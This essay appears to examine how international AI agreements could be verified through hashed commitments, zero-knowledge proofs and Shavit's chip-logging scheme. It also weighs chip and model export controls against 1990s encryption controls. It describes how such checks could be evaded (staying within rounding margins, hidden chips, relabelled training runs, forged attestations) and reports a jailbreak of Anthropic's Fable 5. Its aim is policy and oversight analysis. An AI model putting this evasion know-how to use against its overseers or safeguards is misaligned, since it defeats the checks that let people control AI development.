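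A company can also commit to many files at once and show only a few. It hashes each file, then repeatedly hashes the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. For 10,000 files this takes 14 rounds, so the company can prove that a particular file was among them by producing that file and 14 other fingerprints, without revealing the other files.

A chip's attestation, the signed message used in location checks, can also identify the software the chip is running. In Ansari's description of the H100, Nvidia builds keys into the chip at the factory, the chip loads only control software that Nvidia has signed, and a separate processor checks the chip's signed report. Anyone who extracted the key used to sign these reports could forge them.

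A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a statement is true. An honest person can always give a convincing proof, and a dishonest person almost never can. For example, a mapmaker could prove that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, without revealing the colouring.

1. The mapmaker swaps the three colours around at random, so that all the red countries might become blue, and commits to each country's colour separately.
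2. The checker picks any border.
3. The mapmaker opens the commitments for the two countries on either side, and the checker confirms that the colours differ.
4. They repeat this many times, with a new random swap each time.

The checker sees only two different colours chosen at random, which reveals nothing about the solution. But if the mapmaker has no valid colouring, at least one border is wrong in every round. On a map with 50 borders, a cheating mapmaker has at most a 98 per cent chance of passing one round, and about one chance in 24,000 of passing 500.

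Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that the same trick works for any claim that has a checkable proof, including "I ran this program on the data I committed to and got this result". Modern systems use much more efficient algebra, but they still combine commitments with questions the prover cannot predict.

### Shavit's scheme

The best-known plan for checking training runs uses commitments and repeated calculations, because zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow for large models. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set it out in detail. (Chinchilla was a language model from the company DeepMind.)

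1. **Log.** At random moments, about once every ten days on average, the chip's control software pauses the work and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. It hashes the copy and stores the fingerprint where the owner can't alter it. The owner keeps the copy.
2. **Commit.** The developer keeps a transcript of the training: the data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at intervals. It gives the inspector only the transcript's fingerprints.
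3. **Inspect.** Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners, look for signs of tampering and read the logs.
4. **Match.** For each logged fingerprint, the developer loads the matching transcript into a "trusted cluster", a group of machines that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster checks the transcript against the fingerprints the developer gave earlier.
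5. **Re-run.** The cluster picks some checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and compares the results with the developer's.
6. **Answer.** The cluster tests whether the run obeyed the rules, for instance on total compute. The inspector learns the answer but doesn't see the data or the model.

The logging has to happen at random times because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could briefly load a compliant model. Inspectors also have to examine the chips physically, since an owner with a laboratory can usually defeat a chip's built-in protections, but seldom without leaving marks.

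Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching any forbidden training run of 10^25 operations, half the size of GPT-4's, within a month of its end. The estimate assumed a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

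### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a transcript has 10,000 segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next, and 100 of them are false. By the same arithmetic as for chips recalled to an embassy, the chance that 300 random picks are all true is about

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

so the inspector finds at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time.

The number of checks needed depends much more on the share of segments that are false than on the total number of segments. If 1 per cent are false, 300 checks work about as well for a million segments as for a smaller total. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that it takes 3,200 checks to detect misreporting in 0.1 per cent of segments with 96 per cent confidence. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks will find a false segment just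 3 per cent of the time. Sampling is well suited to enforcing limits on total compute, because a company can't hide a huge training run in a handful of segments, but it would often miss a brief violation, such as a few hours of training on forbidden data about pathogens.

Re-running 300 of 10,000 segments means repeating 3 per cent of the training. GPT-4's training would have taken about 8,700 H100s three months, so a trusted cluster of 256 H100s would need roughly another three months to check it. Dividing the run into a million segments would cut the check to about a day. But the developer would have to store a million checkpoints instead of 10,000, and Shavit notes that each may take terabytes.

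The calculation also assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. AI chips round their results, and small differences build up even when two honest runs use the same data, so the inspector has to accept a near match. A cheat can try to stay within that margin. Shavit adapted the re-running step from proof of learning, an earlier method that other researchers have found ways to fool. If re-running exposed only half of the false segments checked, the inspector would need 600 checks for the same 95 per cent chance of detection.

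Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data before training starts, when they can't know what the chips will log, and that inspectors keep some of their tests secret. Committing in advance is hard for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during training. Shavit left a provably secure version of the scheme to future work, and in April 2026 Ansari still rated proof of training as needing research.

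### Why proving a training run costs more than the run

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted cluster, because the developer could produce it on its own machines and anyone could check it with little computation. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop takes 7.6 milliseconds to check the proof of one training step, but producing the proof takes 17 to 31 seconds.

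*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports the latest measurements, taken on a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a finished model and leaves the model itself unchanged. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one training step took 5,000 times as long as the step itself when the text was 64 tokens long. At 2,048 tokens it took 11,100 times as long, or more than four minutes for a step that takes about 0.02 seconds. The overhead was lower for proving one layer of a model's work when it answers a prompt, at between 249 and 341 times the plain calculation.

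Much of the extra computation comes from the kind of arithmetic the proofs use. AI chips are fast because they do approximate calculations on short numbers, often 8 or 16 bits long. The proofs need exact calculations with remainders, like those for Chaum's coins, often on numbers about 256 bits long. So far, the circuits that make AI chips good at AI have been little help with these calculations.

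A proof also has to account for every intermediate result, most of which an ordinary run discards, and the developer must commit to all these values as well. The 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but the software that proves one fine-tuning step allocates about 2,900 gigabytes of memory in total, working through the model one layer at a time. Training is especially hard to prove because, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, it is long, often randomised, and carries its results forward from one step to the next.

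If the lower overhead, 5,000, applied to GPT-4's training, proving the run in three months would take about 43 million H100s. The world had the equivalent of roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. Full training would probably be even harder to prove, since it changes every number in the model.

These proofs are taking less computation, at least when they are about a finished model. Xia and colleagues list a company's report that a single H100 can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Because proofs are exact and chips' arithmetic is approximate, existing systems prove a rounded version of the calculation. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed a proof that lets both sides round, and showed how to stop a cheat from using the allowed error at each step to make the final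 answer badly wrong. Their result is theoretical, and they did not test it on an AI model.

### Proving less

Developers could avoid most of the computation by committing to every segment of a training run and proving only the segments an inspector asks about. Xia and colleagues call this "commit first, prove later". If proving a segment takes 5,000 times as much computation as running it, proving 300 of 10,000 segments would still take 150 times as much as the training. Proving 300 of a million would take one and a half times as much, which a government might conceivably demand for a very dangerous model. Committing also adds work during training. One fine-tuning system that Xia and colleagues describe commits to intermediate results as it runs and later re-runs samples in protected hardware, which slows training by 11 to 36 per cent.

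Another possibility is to prove something about the finished model rather than its training. In Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't train the model to pass them. The developer then proves the model's score. The main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters. By comparison, an earlier system needed 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters.

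This would suit a rule that developers must test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. It can't enforce a limit on training compute, because the score doesn't depend on how the developer made the model. It also doesn't show that the developer has no other models.

### Protected hardware and trusted machines

Confidential computing is much cheaper. A processor keeps a program and its data in an encrypted area that the machine's owner can't read, and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. A developer could put its model in this area, an auditor could add the tests, and both would see only the results. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reports that running tests on a prototype cost 2.2 times as much as running them on an ordinary processor without this protection, and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip.

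Both sides have to trust the company that made the processor. Researchers have repeatedly broken into SGX, the protected area on Intel's processors, and Ansari treats its history as a warning. The H100 also has a protected area, but Ansari notes that it did not yet cover work spread over many chips, so it could not be used to attest a frontier training run.

A trusted cluster has a similar difficulty. The inspector must be sure that the developer hasn't rigged the machines to approve everything, while the developer must be sure that the inspector hasn't rigged them to leak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "a tall order" for rival states. Someone could alter a chip's design, change the chemistry of a few transistors at the factory, or swap in different silicon during packaging. A software update can't repair such tampering,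 and Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single test could rule it out if the adversary is highly capable.

Cankaya and colleagues' own proposal tries to avoid shared processors when collecting the evidence. They would put devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to record hashes, or fingerprints, of all the traffic. A passive splitter, which is just a piece of glass in the optical fibre, lets the owner see exactly what the inspector receives and confirm that it contains only fingerprints. Where the device needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together. In a standard method, one side commits to a number, the other announces one, the first reveals its number, and they combine the two, so neither can control the result. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration model. The device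 should make it hard to send a secret program's results out through the cables, but it wouldn't stop anyone from running the program in the data centre. Checking the recorded traffic would still require a secure facility that both sides trust.

The table compares the methods. The readiness ratings for re-running, confidential computing and inspections are Ansari's.

| Method | What the two sides must trust | Cost | Readiness |
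|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The mathematics | 5,000 to 11,100 times a fine-tuning step | Too slow for large runs |
| Re-running samples | A shared cluster | 3 per cent of the run in the example above, plus storage | Needs research |
| Confidential computing | The chip's maker | 2.2 to 21.7 times unprotected tests in one prototype | Needs research |
| Hashing a data centre's traffic | Mostly their own devices | A few months' engineering for a demonstration | Design only |
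| On-site inspections | The inspectors | Staff and access | Usable now |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues say they think states could eventually use six largely separate sources of evidence to check compliance: features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They expect states could get around the first three until much more research is done. The other three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat.

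Scher and Thiergart also think most technical methods are years away, and suggest that inspectors with enough access to data centres could often take their place. A treaty signed soon would therefore rely heavily on that access, and inspectors would see more of the work than they would if the cryptography were mature.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if the cryptography holds and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 do not affect it, a developer can truthfully prove that all its declared chips obeyed the rules while it trains a forbidden model on undeclared ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous training comes to need less compute.

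Epoch AI tried to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It linked 15.7 million to a named owner but located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total. From this, Koopmanschap and Barten infer that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site that could train GPT-4 in three months would have about 8,700 H100s, just below that threshold.

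A commitment shows that the data haven't changed, but not that they are what the developer calls them. Xia and colleagues describe a provider that advertises a large model but chooses the model's numbers so that it does no more than a much smaller one. The provider can run this model honestly and produce a valid proof every time. In Shavit's scheme, a developer could report one long training run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by making every run start from random numbers that the inspector can reproduce. A harder problem is that the same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs. Until someone finds a reliable way to tell these from AI training, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, and their owners could misuse them.

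Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might prove that a run stayed below a certain number of operations, or that a model scored below a certain mark, without knowing whether either limit makes the model safe.

### Whose privacy

When supporters of verification talk about privacy, they usually mean the privacy of companies and states. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board considers how to verify claims about AI without undermining "confidentiality or competitive interests". Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or firms to reveal their secrets.

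Zero-knowledge proofs give a developer much of what Hughes meant by privacy, the power to reveal oneself selectively, because they let it reveal only a yes or no. But Hughes wanted people to choose what to reveal, and a developer bound by a treaty has to answer, especially if silence is treated as a sign of guilt, as Shavit proposes. The proofs keep the developer's data and methods secret, but the treaty still limits what it can train.

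Such a system would mostly leave ordinary people alone. Shavit would exempt personal computers, and says that policing them through their hardware would be ethically unacceptable. But customers of AI companies could lose some privacy. In Cankaya and colleagues' scheme, a data centre must keep the traffic it has hashed, including customers' requests and the model's replies, for as long as the agreement requires, so that it can answer later questions about it. The inspector sees only fingerprints, but the company holds an archive that it might otherwise have deleted. A court could demand that archive, or a later government could, as Gilmore feared. Deleting the traffic sooner would reduce the danger but give inspectors less time to ask questions.

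The choice of what to check matters as much as keeping the results secret. Shavit's trusted cluster could check training data for cyberattack instructions, but it could just as easily check for banned books. Scher and Thiergart describe protected hardware that runs only programs both sides have approved, which would let a developer reject a search for banned books. Rival states could reject each other's searches this way, but a company would find it much harder to refuse its own government.

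## Testing the comparison critics draw with encryption

Critics think the history of encryption controls in the 1990s shows that export controls on AI should not exist, in which case nobody would need to prove compliance with them. Many of these critics write about AI as a whole, but the history of encryption is a better guide to some AI controls than to others. A government can restrict three very different things: the chips, the weights that make up a trained model, or access to a model that runs on a company's servers.

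### The critics' case

Corgea's *The crypto wars are back* argues that encryption export controls were futile because the mathematics was public. Any determined adversary could build or buy encryption, and the only people who obeyed the rules were "the people who least need to be stopped". Corgea, which sells security software, was writing about a June 2026 order that restricted two of Anthropic's models.

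In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Michael Aaron Cody (2026) places that order last in a series of failures that includes the investigation of Phil Zimmermann and the Clipper chip. The series also includes the 2013 agreement by members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control "intrusion software", meaning programs for breaking into computers. Their definition also covered the tools that security testers use to find security flaws before criminals do. Researchers and companies protested, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule.

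When the Clinton administration transferred control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, it still hoped to trade easier exports for access to keys, and the controls lasted another three years. Cody's account oversimplifies this by attributing the transfer to officials' realising that nobody could contain published mathematics.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group that Milton Mueller helped to found, criticizes the chip controls. It does not mention encryption, but it makes two of the arguments that software companies made in the 1990s: customers will find other suppliers, and American companies will lose the business. The share of chipmaking equipment that China's factories buy from Chinese suppliers rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Since December 2025, a factory that wants approval for new capacity has had to buy at least half its equipment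 from domestic suppliers. The group also cites Federal Reserve economists who estimated that export controls since 2010 had cost the affected American companies $158 billion in market value and the Chinese companies they targeted $18 billion.

Those losses cover far more than AI chips, and a government that restricts exports for security reasons has already decided to accept some losses. The evidence on equipment matters more, because the controls lose their effect if China can do without American suppliers. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, so the controls probably sped up an existing effort.

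Another of the group's examples has become less convincing. By March 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with a Malaysian cloud company on about 500 Nvidia systems containing some 36,000 chips. At 2.9 million TPP per 72-chip system, the total is about 120 times the limit BIS set in November for data centres that serve Chinese companies. The arrangement exposed a gap in the old rules, and officials have since moved to close it. They could not have done the same for a program that people had already copied.

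The Internet Governance Project observes that the debate has moved from whether chip controls can contain China to how long they can delay it. The project treats this shift as a retreat by supporters of the controls, but asking how long they can delay China assumes that they cause some delay.

Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the delay has already backfired. They say scarcity pushed Chinese companies to build cheap, efficient models and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to many models, Chinese models with downloadable weights had under 2 per cent of the traffic in late 2024. In 2026 they had about 61 per cent of the usage among the leading models.

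OpenRouter's customers compare prices more than most people do, and the figure leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. It also doesn't show what Chinese companies would have built with more chips. They might have made the same efficient models and larger ones too. The figure does show that foreign alternatives to American models are easy to get. Foreign alternatives to American chips are not yet as easy to get.

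### What the Cold War embargo achieved

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, compares the chip controls with another precedent, the embargo that the United States, Japan and most NATO allies maintained against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. These countries agreed on lists of forbidden technology through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Most of the items were physical goods, such as machine tools and computers, so CoCom resembles the chip controls more closely than the encryption dispute does.

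CoCom's lists kept growing. Its members wanted to stop only goods with military value, but civilian industry also supplies an army, so officials could nearly always find a military reason to add something. In 1976 an American study known as the Bucy Report recommended controlling the knowledge needed to make products as well as the products themselves. It suggested that even commercial computers deserved control, because their widespread use would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. The Defense Department later listed fifteen broad areas of critical technology.

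*Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that the present controls have also tended to expand. The first Trump administration started with particular companies. The Biden administration extended controls to a whole industry, although its national security adviser had promised "a high fence around a small yard", meaning strict controls on very few things. The second Trump administration added 80 more Chinese firms to the restricted list within months. Sandfort's prediction about Clipper, that a first control would lead to larger ones, therefore has some support from physical goods too. But controls do not always expand, since the second Trump administration has also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and allowed H200 sales to China.

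Companies also evaded CoCom's controls. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than Soviet industry had been able to make. Investigators discovered that the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had broken the rules by selling the Soviets the milling machines to make them. Violations of this kind caused bitter quarrels among the allies, which the United States made worse by trying to enforce its own rules on allied companies.

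The embargo had some effect despite leaks. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, though he directed the Defense Department's side of the controls and so had some interest in defending them. The CIA reported soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

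It is uncertain how much of that lead came from the embargo, because the Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it did obtain. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats this weakness as perhaps the most important reason for the gap. The United States will not have the same advantage against China, whose companies quickly absorb foreign technology and improve on it. The Cold War record is therefore some evidence that leaky controls can work, but it gives no reason to expect a delay as long as Mountain's.

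### Copies and factories

Defenders of chip controls answer that anyone can copy code for free, whereas very few factories make advanced chips. Some critics of controls on models agree. Cody calls the chip controls the most direct counterargument to the history of failure and says they have measurably slowed China, because chips are physical goods from a few producers. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

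Cody goes too far in adding that nobody can secretly move large numbers of chips across borders, since estimates of smuggling run to hundreds of thousands of chips. A better reply to the critics is that one copy of PGP outside the United States was enough to supply the world, because further copies were free, whereas a smuggled chip adds only its own computing power. The smuggler has to buy, hide and ship the next one too. If smugglers divert 1 per cent of a year's chips, their buyers gain 1 per cent of that year's computing power.

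The reply covers only chips, however. A model's weights are a file, and once a developer publishes them, copying them is about as easy as copying PGP. With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model over the internet. The table applies the premises behind the 1990s arguments to chips, published weights and hosted models.

| Premise | Encryption software, 1990s | AI chips | Published weights | Hosted model |
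|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | Tens of thousands of dollars | Almost nothing, though running it takes chips | Customers get answers, not copies |
| Number of suppliers | Many companies and volunteers | A few designers and one dominant manufacturer | Many developers, and anyone who has a copy | A few leading companies and many followers |
| Foreign availability | Patchy at first, then wide | Limited | Wide, especially from China | Wide for slightly weaker models |
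| Detecting evasion | Almost impossible | Feasible at large sites, hard at small ones | Almost impossible | Requests are visible, nationality is not |
| Who carries the burden | Software companies, and users of weakened products | Chipmakers, cloud companies and their large customers | Developers and researchers | Potentially every customer |
| Protected speech | Source code, under *Junger v. Daley* | Hardly arguable | Arguable | Arguable for the answers |
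| Who suffers if the control fails | Victims of crimes that police cannot solve, and intelligence agencies | Possibly the general public, if forecasts of catastrophic AI are right | The same, and nobody can recall the copies | Targets of attacks, until the company blocks them |

The futility argument is weaker for chips because they are expensive to copy, few companies supply them, and foreign alternatives are limited for now. Foreign availability is the most likely of these to change, as it did for encryption, and it could do so if Huawei manages to make enough good chips. The speech argument barely applies to chips, and individuals bear little of the burden unless officials extend the rules to gaming cards.

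Two of the critics' objections are not in the table because they depend very little on what is being controlled. An official who can refuse a licence without giving reasons has much the same power over a chipmaker as over a programmer, and a licensing office can widen its list of controlled items whatever is already on it. Both objections apply fully to chips. They are reasons to limit officials' power, for example through published criteria and judicial review, but they do not show that chip controls are ineffective.

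### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners who use it to defend important software. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either version.

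Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and that the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The two sides disagreed completely about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon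 and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the stronger model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. The technique led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but its claim, unlike the letter's, is specific enough for outsiders to test.

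On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. It lifted the whole order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

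### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company of a new licence requirement. Officials do not have to publish these letters or ask for comments first. Brian Egan writes in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but he calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

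Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it cited two sources of authority:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A regulation lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

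The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Russian intelligence officer. The letter also depended on the assumption that using a hosted model counts as exporting it. The export rules do cover some transfers inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in California, this counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

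Users of Fable 5 receive its answers, but not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore doubts that Anthropic releases anything to its customers. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

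Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a hosted model by distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of doing this. The risk is real, but it resembles that of reverse-engineering object code. If that risk does not make object code a deemed export, the possibility of distillation should not make an ordinary conversation with Fable 5 one.

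Rozenshtein thinks the government had at least a plausible case based on the model's answers. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That theory would support a ban on particular answers. To justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed.

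BIS's earlier opinions also weakened Commerce's position. Mayer Brown counts three in which the bureau said that remote use was not an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the order a week later. BIS did not repeat the June theory in its November rule on data centres.

A wider difficulty is that export law developed around shipments. The Cato Institute quotes Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who call export law's frameworks "ill-suited to govern AI systems that generate unlimited, dynamic outputs on demand". A licence can describe a thousand chips and name their buyer, but it cannot list the answers a model will give next month.

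### Why a hosted model is like neither a chip nor a program

Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide within hours because the model's weights stay on its servers. The claim that nobody can recall software once it is released was true of Zimmermann's PGP, but it does not apply to a model hosted this way. The order was completely effective at stopping people from using these two models.

It worked much less well as a way of keeping the ability from foreigners, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Cody cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. An earlier version of Mythos succeeded more often, but a customer could switch between the two in minutes. Foreign availability, the weak point of the encryption controls,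 was a much bigger problem here than it is for chips.

The order also helped foreign competitors, as such orders did in the 1990s. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone may download, and advertised that it had no borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as a response to Washington, but Z.ai cannot have built the model overnight. The order gave it a good sales pitch, because foreign hospitals and banks that relied on Fable 5 had just learned that they might lose their software without notice because of a letter they could not read.

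Graylin and Rosenwasser add that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at the leading American companies are foreign-born. The order would have barred a smaller share, because it did not apply to citizens or lawful permanent residents. But it did bar some of the engineers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

Restricting access by nationality would be worse for privacy with a hosted model than with chips. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. To exclude only foreigners, it would have had to check the nationality of every user, including Americans, which is far more intrusive than asking who owns a company that rents 760 chips. Dishonest users would still get through. In 2025, a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations by posing as a security firm carrying out authorised tests.

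However, the host of a model can see what each customer asks and refuse particular requests, which neither a chip exporter nor the publisher of a program can do. The filter that settled the dispute worked this way and was much narrower than the order. But it reduces privacy, because Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Gilmore would have objected to storing the data even if he trusted the company.

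Of the 1990s complaints, Bernstein's objection that officials were making up their own rules under a broad law best fits the June order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that Commerce published no criteria and acted against a company the administration already disliked. In February the President had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The order's supporters can point out that Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. On 26 June another developer released its newest models to only a small group of partners at the government's request.

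Anthropic said in June that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Few cypherpunks would have agreed, but they too would have objected to a confidential letter that set no standard.

### Weights that anyone can download

Published weights are the closest match to the encryption software of the 1990s. Cody says that a trained model can cross a border in seconds, but this is an exaggeration for large models. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each it takes up about 671 gigabytes and needs about an hour and a half to send over a one-gigabit connection. The transfer time matters to a company guarding secret weights, because a slow theft is easier to notice, but it makes no difference once the company has published them.

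The export rules exempt software and technology that their owner has published. The AI Diffusion Rule would have kept that exemption and controlled only the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A government that wants to restrict weights must therefore act before they are published, and the judges in *Bernstein* were troubled by a rule that stopped someone from publishing. Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, though, because people can't read hundreds of billions of numbers the way they read code.

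Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have claimed the exemption for Fable 5 because so many people used it. This claim would have been awkward to combine with the argument that using a model is not an export, which depends on customers never receiving the model. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have widely disseminated something that no customer had received. The exemption suits GLM-5.2 much better.

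Controls on published weights would face nearly every objection that defeated the encryption controls. The main difference is that PGP ran on any home computer, whereas V3 at full size needs a server full of expensive chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how many copies of a published model a country runs, even though no rule can limit copying of the weights.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

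A method of breaking a cipher is harder to confine than a file because a person can memorize it. In 2026, AI companies began to find such methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

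Other discoveries stayed secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

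On 2 December the NSA publicly urged the operators of national security systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods and hope to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, but they did not announce a pause.

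In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026), a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, supports care in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. She supports careful disclosure because the operators of vulnerable systems need time to repair them. She opposes slowing discovery for two reasons. People trust a cipher only because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts mean less reason for trust. And nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but mathematicians without such a commercial interest have long held the same view.

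Her second reason is the futility argument again, and it is stronger here than for chips. Anyone may find a weakness in a cipher, though finding these seems to have taken unreleased models that very few companies have. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimated in January, and the American findings date from the summer, Chinese companies might find the same weaknesses early in 2027. That is before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish protecting their own systems. A pause in American research would not delay the Chinese work, and it could leave defenders unaware of the next weakness.

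Goldwasser's argument accounts less well for theft. If a foreign agency can copy a laboratory's results, each new result gives it something more to steal, which a pause would prevent. The choice then depends on whether the laboratories can keep their secrets for longer than their rivals need to find the same weaknesses. Outsiders cannot judge this because the companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

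The cypherpunks wanted everyone to have strong ciphers. Publishing a method of attack leaves people less secure, at least until they replace the ciphers it breaks, so someone who would have published PGP in 1991 could consistently keep quiet about these weaknesses for a few months. The cypherpunks' distrust of officials is harder to answer, because the NSA knows of the weaknesses while the public waits, and one of its jobs is to read other people's messages. Its public advice to replace the vulnerable systems is some evidence that, in this case, the agency put protecting communications ahead of intercepting them.

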